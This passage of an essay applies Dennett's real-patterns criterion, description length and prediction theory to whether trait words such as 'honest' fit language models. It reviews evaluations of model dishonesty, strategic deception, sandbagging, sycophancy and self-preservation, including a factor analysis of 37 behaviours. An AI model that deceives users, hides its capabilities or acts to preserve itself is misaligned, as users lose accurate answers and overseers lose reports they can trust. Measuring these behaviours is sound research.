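Information theorists call this quantity the binary entropy. It is close to 0 when exceptions are rare, and it reaches 1 when half the dots are wrong. For 900 dots, the approximate costs are:

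| Noise rate | Bits for the exceptions | Saving over the bit map |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

Stating the rule takes a few more bits. At 50% noise, this makes the message slightly longer than the bit map, because there are so many exceptions that the rule no longer shortens the description.

A rule can have many exceptions and still describe something. This suits trait words, because nobody expects an honest person never to lie. Dennett also points out that we often don't care which dots are wrong. For some purposes it is enough to know that a frame is bar code with 25% noise, and then two frames with different wrong dots count as the same. Similarly, "This model misleads its users 10% of the time" gives a rate without identifying the occasions.

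### Rival patterns in the same data

Two people can find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses bar code and accepts a high error rate. Brown finds some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and his more complicated rule is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown claims his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich with much less work. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, since both men do better than chance, and that the choice between them depends on practical matters, such as how dangerous mistakes are and how much time there is to calculate.

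If Jones is wrong 25% of the time, listing his exceptions takes about 730 bits per frame, while listing Brown's takes about 258. Brown's total description is shorter as long as his rule takes no more than about 470 extra bits to state. Even then, Jones's description is shorter than the bit map. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern remains real after someone finds a better one, so a broad trait word could still describe a real pattern even if a list of narrower tendencies were more accurate.

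Dennett takes the same view of people. Jones and Brown might attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Each might predict her behaviour well over the years, even though they sometimes disagree and each puts his own failures down to noise. If their successes show no pattern that would let either man improve his account, Dennett thinks no deeper fact settles what Ella really believes. He doesn't accept every claimed pattern as real, though. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, but he notes that people have got rich only by selling those patterns to others, never by betting on them.

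### Between Fodor and Churchland

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought successful prediction was not enough to make beliefs real. The brain also had to contain the same pattern in a purer form, much as Dennett's program contains a perfect bar code before the noise is added. Dennett replies that a very different process can produce a similar picture. He scattered black dots around five positions along a frame, which gave blurred bands. He then repeatedly placed a narrow window, three dots high, at random on the frame and changed every dot inside it to the majority colour. Fairly sharp edges appeared, although nothing in the process specified where an edge should be. A careful observer can tell these frames from the earlier ones, but "bar code" may be the most sensible description of both. Someone who calls Llama sycophantic, despite its separate directions for factual and opinion sycophancy,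 can make the same reply.

Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people would stop explaining behaviour by beliefs, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently detailed account of the brain would predict more, including some of what now looks like noise, but he objects to how much work those predictions would take.

He illustrates it with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and all other cells turn off. This rule produces "gliders", groups of five cells that travel diagonally across the grid, and many other moving shapes. In principle, someone could build a chess computer out of them, on a grid of roughly ten trillion cells. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to every cell for hundreds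 of thousands of steps. An observer who recognised it as a chess player could instead look for White's best move. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it takes far less effort.

Churchland's expectation could still come true, and so could its counterpart for trait words. The latter would require a list of features that predicts a model's behaviour better than the trait word does and isn't so long and laborious to use that it loses this advantage.

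### From dots to traits

To turn the criterion into a test for a trait, we can replace the dots with trials. Each trial is a situation in which a model could mislead its user, and the result is either that it does (a failure) or that it doesn't. The cost of a description then has two parts:

total cost = bits for the description + bits for the behaviour, given the description

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, recommends this sum because no procedure can compute the shortest description of arbitrary data. His example is the string 0110111001101110. On a simplified count, "repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits but gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12. "Repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10. Copying the string takes 16 bits, so the second description has the lowest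 total of the three. But a description he doesn't list, "repeat 01101110 twice", takes 8 bits and gets no digits wrong, for a total of 8. The method can rank only the descriptions that somebody has proposed, and a comparison of trait words has the same limitation.

For a trait, the description consists of one or more failure rates. A standard code length for a rate is ½ log₂(n) bits, where n is the number of trials used to estimate it. The estimate's uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so only about √n values are worth distinguishing, and specifying one of them takes ½ log₂(n) bits. The length is about 3.3 bits for 100 trials and 5 bits for 1,000.

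Suppose researchers test a model in 10 kinds of situation, with 100 trials of each. A complete record of the results takes 1,000 bits. The researchers could instead use a single failure rate for everything, which corresponds to a single trait word, or a separate rate for each kind of situation. They could also sort the kinds into two groups with one rate per group, which takes another 10 bits to record the group each kind belongs to. The table gives the total number of bits for two possible sets of results.

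| Description | Every kind fails at 10% | Five kinds fail at 2%, five at 18% |
|---|---|---|
| One rate | 474 bits | 474 bits |
| Ten rates | 502 bits | 444 bits |
| Two groups | 488 bits | 430 bits |

In the first case, encoding the behaviour takes 1,000 × H(0.1), or 469 bits, under either description. Stating one rate adds 5 bits and stating ten adds 33, so the single word gives the shorter description. Real results would scatter somewhat around 10%, even if the underlying rates were identical. Fitting ten rates to that scatter would save only 6 or 7 bits on average, much less than the 28 extra bits they require.

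In the second case, the overall rate is still 10%, so the description using the single word takes as many bits as before. With the right rate for each kind, the behaviour takes 500 × H(0.02) + 500 × H(0.18), or about 411 bits. Adding a separate rate for each of the ten parts brings the total to 444 bits, which is still less than the single broad word needs. Two narrower words give the shortest description, at 430 bits including their two rates and the 10 bits for sorting.

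The result can also depend on the amount of data. Suppose that five kinds fail at 8% and five at 12%. With 100 trials of each kind, describing the results takes 474 bits using one rate and 485 using two groups. With 1,000 trials of each, it takes about 4,697 bits using one rate and about 4,680 using two groups. A single word may therefore give the shorter description only because there are too few trials to justify a distinction. With enough trials, splitting may give the shorter description even if the difference is too small for most users to care about.

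A shared rate is also only the simplest thing a trait word could mean. We expect even honest people to lie more when telling the truth would get them fired. Similarly, a model might fabricate more often about law than about arithmetic and still have a general tendency that raises or lowers both rates. To find evidence of such a tendency, we would have to see the rates rise and fall together across models, and the example has only one model.

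### Lost socks and spelling mistakes

In the second case above, describing the results with a single rate takes 474 bits, far fewer than the complete record. By Dennett's original criterion, the broad word would still describe a real pattern, even though splitting it describes the data better. But most of that reduction comes from failures being rare. Suppose that in the first case we replaced one of the ten kinds of dishonesty with spelling mistakes in French, and the model misspelled French words 10% of the time. One rate for "dishonesty or bad French" would compress the results exactly as well as one rate for dishonesty.

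Dennett's "lost sock center" is the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he has ever lost. It is as precisely defined as a centre of gravity, but it is useless. Likewise, anyone can average ten test scores and call the result an honesty score. The average will be well defined whatever the scores are, but it may be useless.

His answer is that abstractions are justified by their usefulness, and precision alone doesn't make them useful. This rules out the socks example more easily than the French one, because a single rate for lying and spelling does shorten the record of the trials already run. But it gives no reason to expect the two rates to keep matching. If researchers tried an eleventh kind of dishonesty, a general tendency would give them some idea of the result, while a coincidence would not. Compressing existing results can't distinguish a general tendency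 from a coincidence, so the test also needs held-out situations.

### Does the answer depend on the language?

Another objection is that the length of a message depends on the language it is written in. If the sender and the receiver agree in advance to call one of the frames "A", a single letter conveys all 900 dots. Dennett replies that the code has to handle any frame. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so a code that named each one would need names as long as the bit map.

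The word "dishonest" is also short partly because the listener already knows what it covers. This doesn't skew the comparison in the worked example, because all three descriptions use the same ten kinds of situation and the same rule for what counts as misleading. If one description needed a complicated rule, with special provisions for fiction, role-play and jokes, the bits for that rule would have to be included in its total.

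The length of the shortest description also depends on which general-purpose language it is written in. A theorem of information theory limits this difference to a constant, however much data there is, because a program can translate one such language into another. But the constant may be hundreds of bits, and in both columns of the table the best description was only 14 bits shorter than the second best. With so little data, researchers could reach the conclusion they wanted by choosing a convenient code. They should choose the code before they see the results, or collect enough data that the choice doesn't matter.

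Which patterns get noticed depends partly on the observer. If someone rewrites a noisy frame in base 16, people can no longer see the squares, and creatures with other senses might notice patterns that we miss. Dennett thinks such patterns were there all along. According to Gładziejewski, how far a given description compresses the data is not up to the observer, but the choice among several good descriptions depends on how much detail she can do without and how much calculation she can manage. The single word could then be right for a member of the public choosing a chatbot, and the two narrower ones for a developer trying to fix it.

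### Are there too many patterns?

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that Dennett's approach cannot separate real patterns from bogus ones at all. Any set of data can be written as the sum of a pattern and a remainder, whatever pattern one chooses:

data = pattern A + remainder A = pattern B + remainder B = …

Scientists use this freedom. Measurements of sea height show an ellipsoid, about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. They also show broad hills and valleys caused by variations in gravity, such as a difference of about 150 metres between Iceland and Sri Lanka. A difference of 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal reflects smaller influences such as tides, currents and wind. Data treated as noise for one purpose can be evidence for another. Astronomers studying starlight used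 to disregard the traces of atmospheric ozone in their data, until a researcher used those traces to reconstruct the ozone's history.

McAllister rejects both prediction and compression as tests of which patterns are real. He argues that a pattern that predicts badly is still present in the new data, only with more noise, and that any limit on the noise would be arbitrary. How well a pattern compresses the data depends on what else is in the data. A genuine cause may account for most of the variation in one experiment and very little in another, where a meaningless pattern happens to compress the results better. He concludes that all patterns are real.

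A noise limit of 50% does not look arbitrary, because at that level someone who knows the bar code pattern guesses the next dot no better than someone who doesn't. Counting the bits needed to state a pattern also excludes most of McAllister's candidates, because a typical arrangement of 900 dots takes about 900 bits to specify. Fewer than one in a thousand possible frames has a description that saves more than ten bits.

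McAllister could answer that brevity and successful bets matter to us but don't show which patterns have causes in the world. He may be right, but his conclusion doesn't support eliminating trait words, because if every pattern is real, so is dishonesty. It mainly makes "real" a less interesting label, and we can still ask whether one description predicts or compresses better than another. His point about compression also matters in practice. A lasting tendency might be hard to see in one set of tests because the questions were ambiguous or the scoring was poor, so one failure to compress is weak evidence that the tendency doesn't exist.

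### Two stricter standards

The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross accept much of Dennett's approach but count fewer patterns as real. According to the definition McAllister quotes from their 2007 book, a real pattern must support predictions about unobserved cases, and its encoding must have less "logical depth" than the bit map. Logical depth is roughly the amount of computation needed to produce the data from a very short description. The pattern must also be indispensable, meaning that no other real pattern of lower logical depth allows the same predictions.

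We can apply the spirit of this condition to the worked example by counting bits instead of logical depth. When the model fails 2% of the time in five kinds of situation and 18% of the time in another five, the broad word is dispensable, because the two narrower words describe the results better and use fewer bits in total. Dennett would accept all three words, whereas Ladyman and Ross's approach favours the narrower two.

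McAllister objects that the definition refers to what a "physically possible device" could compute, and so relies on current physics to decide what is real. He also objects that it allows only one real pattern in each set of data, though Ladyman and Ross give no reason to expect only one. Suñé and Martínez keep the idea of indispensability but base their criterion on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one thing given another. This is a natural way to ask how much information a trait word adds once we have the list of parts.

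*Real Patterns* treats a simple high-level model as a compressed version of more detailed behaviour. Tyler Millhouse's *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that data scientists' practice undermines this view. A model can be short because it omits most of the detail, in which case its brevity doesn't show that it captures the detail efficiently.

Millhouse's own proposal concerns the interpretation that connects a pattern to a physical system. The more complex that interpretation has to be, the less real the pattern is likely to be, according to the Santa Fe Institute's summary. The institute mentions a brain scan that appeared to show activity in a dead salmon, but the analysis had created that pattern.

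This standard guards against defending a trait word by explaining away each counterexample. Someone determined to call a model honest could explain one falsehood as a misunderstanding, the next as role-play and a third as politeness. With enough of these explanations, the word would fit any behaviour. Dennett recognises this danger too, describing an interpreter who saves a failed prediction by insisting that a woman mistook the bullets in a gun for foil-wrapped chocolates. For trait words, a reasonable safeguard is to write the scoring rule down in advance, keep it short and apply it to every answer.

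### Where in a language model are the patterns?

In 2026 linguists and philosophers argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* about real patterns in language models. They were discussing grammar, but much of the argument carries over to traits. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) discusses sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb has to agree with "keys" although "cabinet" is closer. Even GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in all but a few test cases.

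The processes inside the model that produce this behaviour are probably messy, and may correspond only loosely to a category like "grammatical subject". Futrell and Mahowald argue that the category would still be needed, because an account of agreement in terms of neural circuits alone would be hopelessly complicated. They add that a model trained to predict text has to learn compressed representations of it, so if grammar is a real pattern in language, it should help make that compression possible.

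In a commentary published with the article, the philosophers Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman ask where these patterns are supposed to be, whether in the text that speakers and models produce or in the minds of speakers. They also suspect that the comparison with Dennett is backwards. In the Game of Life, complicated shapes appear above a simple rule, whereas Futrell and Mahowald put the complicated detail at the bottom and the simple rules of grammar on top. Nefdt and Ladyman nevertheless argue, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, that language models are good scientific models of certain aspects of human language.

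Raphaël Millière, another philosopher, agrees that grammar is a real pattern but thinks researchers can establish something stronger. Many statistical regularities count as real patterns, whereas an algorithm specifies the steps a system takes to get from input to output. In a test he describes for finding an algorithm, researchers run a model on a sentence with a singular subject, such as "The key to the cabinets", and on another with a plural subject. They then take the activations thought to represent the subject's number in the second run and insert them into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now prefer "are" to "is", and similar swaps should work across many sentences.

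Millière warns that any network could be said to carry out any algorithm if the mapping between them is elaborate enough. He therefore wants the mapping to be reasonably simple, much as Millhouse does, and the algorithm to predict what happens under new interventions and with unfamiliar inputs.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, answer that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life, because what underlies a belief is notoriously complex. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so the head probably doesn't contain a separate item for each belief. Futrell and Mahowald share Millière's enthusiasm for looking inside models, but doubt that the algorithms will be as clean as he hopes. They add that an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there.

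Trait words describe behaviour, so the fairly clear answer to Nefdt and Ladyman's question is that the pattern has to be in the behaviour. But the comparison with grammar makes the case for trait words look stronger than it is. Subject-verb agreement has few exceptions, and linguists have checked it on many new sentences constructed to rule out simpler explanations. A pattern described by a rate of dishonesty has many exceptions, and its usefulness depends much more on how well the rate holds in situations nobody has tested.

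## Prediction: what a trait score adds to a list of its parts

Anyone who can predict a series of results can also compress it, but the reverse doesn't hold. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) make this point in *Computational Mechanics* before defining patterns by prediction. Prediction is also the harder test for trait words, because a word such as "honesty" has to improve the predictions of someone who already has separate rates for the four kinds of dishonesty. Information theory limits how large that improvement can be.

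### The limit on a score computed from its parts

Suppose a model's honesty score is the average of its four failure rates. Rates of 10%, 10%, 10% and 10% give a score of 10%, and so do rates of 0%, 0%, 0% and 40%. A reader can calculate the score from the four rates but can't do the reverse.

The general result is the data-processing inequality. Write P for the list of parts, S for any score computed from P alone, and Y for the model's behaviour in some new situation. Then

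I(S; Y) ≤ I(P; Y)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove a version for processes that unfold in time: no summary of a process's past predicts its future better than the complete past does. A cleverer formula doesn't help, since a weighted average or a count of the worst failures is still computed from the same list. At best the score ties with the list, which happens when the details it leaves out have no bearing on Y.

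But the inequality describes an ideal observer who knows the true rates and exactly how they relate to the new behaviour. Real researchers have to estimate both from a limited number of tests, with limited time for calculation. They also want predictions about kinds of situation that aren't on the list.

### How much data a separate rate needs

Suppose that a model fails 10% of the time on average, over many kinds of situation, and that researchers run n trials of each kind. The failure rate they observe for any one kind has a typical error of about

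√(0.1 × 0.9 / n)

With 10 trials, this is about 9.5 percentage points. A single pooled rate uses the trials of every kind, so chance affects it much less. However, it is wrong about each kind by the distance between that kind's true rate and the average. The pooled rate therefore predicts better as long as the true rates vary by less than about 9.5 points, measured as a standard deviation. The threshold falls as the number of trials grows:

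| Trials of each kind | The pooled rate predicts better if true rates vary by less than about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 points |
| 100 | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 0.95 points |

These figures leave out some small corrections, which would lower the first one to about 9.

In the earlier example, where half of the kinds fail at 2% and half at 18%, each kind's rate is 8 points from the 10% average. After 10 trials of each kind, a single rate for all kinds predicts slightly better than a separate rate for each. After 100 trials, the separate rates are clearly better, which agrees with the description lengths.

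Researchers can also combine the two. The best simple estimate for one kind is a weighted average of its own observed rate and the pooled rate, where its own rate gets the weight

s² / (s² + v/n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true rates, and v is the average of p(1 − p) over the kinds, which is about 0.084 in this example. The weight is 43% after 10 trials and 88% after 100. If a kind has no failures in its first 10 trials, its estimated failure rate is about 5.7% rather than zero. For a kind with no trials, the weight is zero and the estimate is the average of 10%.

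A trait word is most useful in this last case, because a list of separate rates has no entry for a kind of dishonesty that nobody has tested. This is consistent with the inequality, since anyone who has the list can compute the average. But they also have to assume that the new kind resembles the old ones, and they can't learn this from the list. Someone who calls all these kinds of conduct "dishonest" is making that assumption. If it is false, pooling can make the predictions worse.

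### Groupings that lose nothing useful

A screens off B from Y if B doesn't improve our prediction of Y once we know A, so that P(Y | A, B) = P(Y | A). A list of parts always screens off a score computed from it. A trait word would be ideal if the reverse were also true. Once we knew a model's honesty score, learning which kinds of dishonesty it was most prone to would not improve our predictions of its behaviour in new situations.

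Shalizi and Crutchfield describe the best possible groupings of this sort, which they call causal states. Two pasts of a process belong to the same causal state if and only if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. For example, suppose a device prints a zero after every one, and prints a zero or a one with equal probability after every zero. It has infinitely many possible pasts but only two causal states, because once the last symbol is known, earlier symbols don't help predict what comes next. The table compares three ways of grouping the pasts. Memory is the average number of bits needed to record which group the past belongs to.

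| Grouping | Memory | Uncertainty about the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| All pasts together | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |
| By the last symbol | 0.92 bits | 0.67 bits |
| By the last two symbols | 1.58 bits | 0.67 bits |

Grouping all pasts together loses information about the future, while keeping the last two symbols uses extra memory without improving prediction. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove in general that no grouping of pasts predicts better than the causal states, and that any grouping that predicts equally well only subdivides them, except in cases with zero probability. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* calls these equally predictive groupings disguised versions of the causal states.

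They credit Dennett with the first account of patterns built around predictors that tolerate error, but note that he gave little mathematical detail and considered one picture at a time. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* adds that randomness is easy to compress if the aim is to reproduce the statistics of a process instead of one particular result. Dennett's frame of noise takes 900 bits to copy exactly, but someone who wants another frame *like* it only has to toss a coin 900 times.

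To apply this to traits, we can replace pasts with models' test records, and futures with their behaviour in situations outside the tests. Two models then belong in the same class if they would behave alike in all those situations. If the classes could be arranged along a single scale, one honesty score would be enough. But if models varied independently in how much they fabricate and how much they hide errors, one score would group together models that behave differently, and we would need two. A list of internal features can have the opposite fault of making distinctions that don't affect behaviour. For example, when predicting what Claude 3 Sonnet will do, we need to distinguish its eleven features for San Francisco only if they lead to different behaviour.

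Nobody has enough data to find a language model's causal states, and the theorems assume a process whose statistics don't change over time. The name is a little misleading, since Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" in a very weak sense, close to one kind of event regularly following another. The states summarise what usually comes next, but don't show what would happen if someone changed the system.

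The classes also depend on what the observer wants to predict. Shalizi and Moore argue in *What Is a Macrostate?* that, for physical quantities such as temperature, the choice of what to observe is subjective, but the dynamics of the system then determine the best grouping. Similarly, researchers can choose which behaviours they care about, but whether "honest" is a good grouping for predicting them is then a matter of fact.

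### Children's cheating and adults' questionnaires

Psychologists have asked the same question about people for a century. In 1928, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published the results of tests that gave schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. The correlation between a child's honesty in any two situations was only about 0.20, so one test accounted for about 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation in another. Correlations this low are part of the case for doubting that most people have global traits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Doris and Gilbert Harman share that doubt but accept that people have local traits.

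A correlation of 0.20 is weak for predicting a single test from another, but averages do much better. If every pair of tests correlates at r, the averages of two separate sets of k tests correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.20 and k = 10, this comes to 0.71. The average of ten tests would correlate with one further test at only 0.38. A child's general honesty would therefore be a fairly good guide to how often the child cheats over a school year, but a poor guide to whether the child cheats on a particular spelling test. Later reanalyses of the data, including one by Roger Burton in 1963, found some evidence of a modest general tendency.

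If all the correlations really were equal, the ten separate results would also add nothing to the average, at least for the usual linear predictions. No test would resemble the new one more than the others did, so none would deserve extra weight. But if cheating on arithmetic predicted cheating on spelling much better than stealing did, the full list would predict cheating on spelling better than the average alone.

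A modern counterpart is Honesty-Humility, a broad trait that psychologists measure by questionnaire. People who score high on it tend to be sincere and fair-minded. *Cheating to benefit others* (Thielmann et al., 2023) cites large combined analyses of experiments in which participants could gain by misreporting a chance outcome. These analyses found a medium-sized negative correlation between the trait and cheating. The broad score is therefore linked to actual conduct, but this doesn't show that it predicts conduct better than its parts would.

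Most personality questionnaires add up answers to many items, such as whether the person keeps things tidy, to score five broad traits known as the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Between the items and the five traits are narrower traits called facets. In one study, researchers compared the three levels by using each to predict ten outcomes in people whose data they had not used to build the predictions. The five traits explained a median of 4.2% of the variance, the facets 5.9% and the items 9.7%. *Successful explanations start with accurate descriptions* (Seeboth and Mõttus, 2018) also recommends using items as markers for more accurate prediction.

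The items had more than twice the predictive value of the broad traits, so the broad scores evidently discard useful details. *Nuanced HEXACO* nevertheless describes broad traits as useful summaries of how people differ, and treats using them as compatible with studying narrower traits, which may number in the hundreds. The advantage of items also depends on having enough people to estimate a weight for each item. Researchers can test thousands of people, but there are far fewer independently developed language models.

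### One component for 37 behaviours

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) measured how far desirable behaviours go together in language models. They tested 24 models from nine developers in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours in six categories, including honesty, safety and non-manipulation. Many scenarios put the model under pressure over several turns. In one, a user defends a flawed business plan by mentioning experience at a startup accelerator, and the model passes if it maintains its criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the responses from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary).

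The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variance, then the one that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. Only the first explained more than its counterpart in random data normally would. Of the correlations between pairs of behaviours, 95.3% were positive, and the mean was 0.54, compared with 0.20 for Hartshorne and May's children. Petrova and Burden interpret this as a general factor of alignment, roughly the extent to which a model behaves as people intend, and compare it with the general factor in human intelligence tests.

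They also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978. Alpha measures how consistently a set of tests measures the same thing, but it is this high almost entirely because there are many tests, so it adds little further support. For standardised scores, alpha has the same formula as the correlation between two averages, and with k = 37 tests and a mean correlation of r = 0.54 it comes to 0.98. Even a mean correlation of 0.20 would produce an alpha of 0.90.

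A behaviour's loading is its correlation with the component. Loadings ranged from 0.963 for strategic deception to 0.232 for sandbagging (hiding one's capabilities), except for one that was lower. Nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on sandbagging, so there was little variation to predict.

The exception was self-preservation, with a loading of −0.113. Petrova and Burden suggest that it may be independent of general alignment or even opposed to it, and that well-aligned models show less self-preserving behaviour. But if a score of 5 means good conduct here, as it does for the other behaviours, a negative loading would mean that better-aligned models are slightly *more* self-preserving. The loading is also close to zero, and with 24 models, a correlation of that size is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.3. The safest reading is that the general factor doesn't help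 predict self-preservation in these tests.

Capability is one of several other possible reasons for such a strong first component. Scores on the general factor correlated at 0.72 with an independent index of capabilities for the 19 models with index scores, so the two share about 52% of their variance. If two typical behaviours correlate at 0.54, and each is related to capability only through the general factor, holding capability constant would reduce their correlation to about 0.36. Capability could therefore explain a good part of the pattern, but not all of it.

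Developers' training practices may also explain the correlations. A company that invests heavily in safety training probably works on lying, manipulation and dangerous requests together. Its models would then do well on all three, even if each improvement came from separate training. The closed models averaged 4.05 and the open ones 3.41, which fits this explanation. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their correlations can't distinguish a unified tendency from similar training across objectives. The study also has few models for 37 behaviours, and several come from the same developer, so they aren't fully independent.

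Finally, a single AI model judged all the responses. If it tended to favour a certain cautious style, models with that style would have scored higher on every behaviour, which would raise all the correlations. On a sample of 50 scenarios, its scores correlated at 0.84 with the average scores of human raters, which limits how large such a bias could be. But the judge and the human raters often gave different reasons for their scores and agreed very little on which specific faults a response contained.

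### Does "aligned" make "honest" redundant?

Even if the general factor is genuine, it supports a broader word than "honest", which is the opposite problem from splitting. A score for "aligned" might predict a model's honesty as well as a score for "honest" does. If so, a model's record on flattery or privacy would be as useful as its record on omission for predicting whether it fabricates sources.

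Strategic deception, which has the strongest loading, is plainly a form of dishonesty, but Petrova and Burden put it under non-manipulation. The general factor predicts it almost perfectly, so a separate honesty factor may have little left to explain.

To find out, researchers would need to check whether honest behaviours go together more closely than the general factor implies. Suppose that fabrication and omission each have a loading of 0.9. The general factor alone would make them correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If their actual correlation were 0.81, "honest" would add nothing to "aligned". If it were 0.90, their correlation with the general factor held constant would be

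(0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.47

and knowing about one would still help predict the other. The analysis found no second component stronger than chance, so it gives no sign of a separate honesty factor. With 24 models, though, it could easily have missed one.

A similar test has been done on people. In *Who lies?*, Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 16 studies of cheating and asked, among other things, whether other basic personality traits improve the prediction once Honesty-Humility is known. For language models, we could test whether an honesty score improves predictions made from a general alignment score, and vice versa. The answers might differ between behaviours.

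Petrova and Burden suggest that a general alignment score might predict behaviours nobody has tested. They computed the factor behind this score from all 37 behaviours, so their analysis doesn't test the suggestion. A simple check would be to compute the factor from 36 behaviours, use it to predict how a new set of models will do on the remaining one, and repeat this for each behaviour.

### Differences between models and consistency within one

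All these correlations compare models with one another. They show that a model that does better than others on one behaviour usually does better on the rest, but they don't show how behaviours are connected within a single model. Suppose five models fail at rates of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and each has the same rate for all four kinds of dishonesty. The rates would correlate perfectly across the five models, but the worst model's failures could still be independent of one another. If we already knew that its rate was 40%, catching it in a fabrication would not help us predict whether it will hide its next error.

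Conversely, five models might all have an overall lying rate of 10%, with each model's lies concentrated in a few conversations. Comparing the models' rates would show no difference in honesty, but within a conversation, one lie would strongly predict more.

"This model is dishonest" usually refers to a lasting difference from other models, which someone choosing a model needs to know about. "It is being dishonest today" describes something temporary, and that is what someone already talking to the model needs to know. A study can support either statement without supporting the other.

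### One number for sixteen answers

The best evidence of consistency within a model concerns beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief in a fact, could predict its answers to many different questions. The facts were whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment will produce a higher result, with 500 cases of each. For each case, they asked the model three questions about how likely the fact was and 13 that required a decision that depended on it.

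A single number can encode almost anything if the rule for decoding it is complicated enough, so they used a very simple rule. If z is the belief, a number between 0 and 1, the probability of saying yes to a decision is given by

log-odds of yes = α + β × log-odds of z

with β greater than zero. A stronger belief can therefore only make a yes more likely. The rule also assumes that z screens off the 16 answers from one another: once we know the belief, no answer tells us anything more about the rest.

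The researchers fitted α and β on some cases. On new cases, they inferred z from a model's answers about likelihood and used it to predict the model's decisions, and also did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly between 80% and 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. Less capable models were much harder to predict. In something like a test of splitting, the researchers used two numbers for each case instead of one and found no detectable improvement.

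A harder test worded equivalent decisions in three ways. The model might be told to act if the probability was above one third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to decide whether to accept a bet that wins two points or loses one. Smolin and Wilder fitted their rule to two of these framings in two of the areas, then predicted the model's decisions under the third framing in the third area. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models. Weaker models often behaved differently when the same decision was presented as a bet.

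Defenders of trait words need this kind of result, in which a coarse description predicts answers in situations that weren't used to fit it. But this description is narrower than a trait. All 16 questions about a case concern the same fact, so a competent model has good reason to answer them consistently. Fabricating a trial and hiding an arithmetic mistake have no such obvious connection. The belief also changes from case to case, while a trait is supposed to last.

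A model's answer can change between attempts at the same case. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a case depended on which reasoning the model had produced. Answers helped predict one another even when they followed different reasoning, but usually did so better when they followed the same reasoning. Because one conversation partly reflects the reasoning the model happened to produce in it, it is better to test for a lasting trait in many separate conversations.

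### Asking models about themselves

The data-processing inequality applies only to scores computed from the parts. A trait score from another source, such as a questionnaire, could contain information that the list lacks. Questionnaires are also easy to run, so they would be very useful if models' self-descriptions predicted their behavior.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared questions about the Big Five with questions about a specific behaviour, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a risky card game. They gave 11 models the questions and the behavioural tasks under about 54 conditions each, varying settings such as the system prompt and the randomness of the output. For each model, they then calculated whether its answers and its behaviour were correlated across those conditions.

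When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions do. The Big Five questions predicted essentially nothing. Of 88 correlations between Big Five scores and behaviour, only three were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about four, and two of the three went in the wrong direction. The results for specific questions changed when the task took place in a separate conversation:

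| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the correlation disappeared. The models answered the questions fairly similarly in both conversations, but their behaviour changed. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that in the shared conversation, the questionnaire had influenced how sycophantic the models were. On implicit bias, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes relied on them more, so the reports did predict behaviour, but in the opposite direction. Pooled over the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across conversations.

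The honesty task measured how reliably a model states and updates its confidence in its answers. This is a narrow part of honesty and differs from all four behaviours in the supplement example, so the result supports the word "honest" less than it appears to. Success with a question about one specific behaviour is also weak evidence that a broad trait predicts well. If anything, the failure of the Big Five questions matches the finding in people that narrow descriptions predict better than broad ones.

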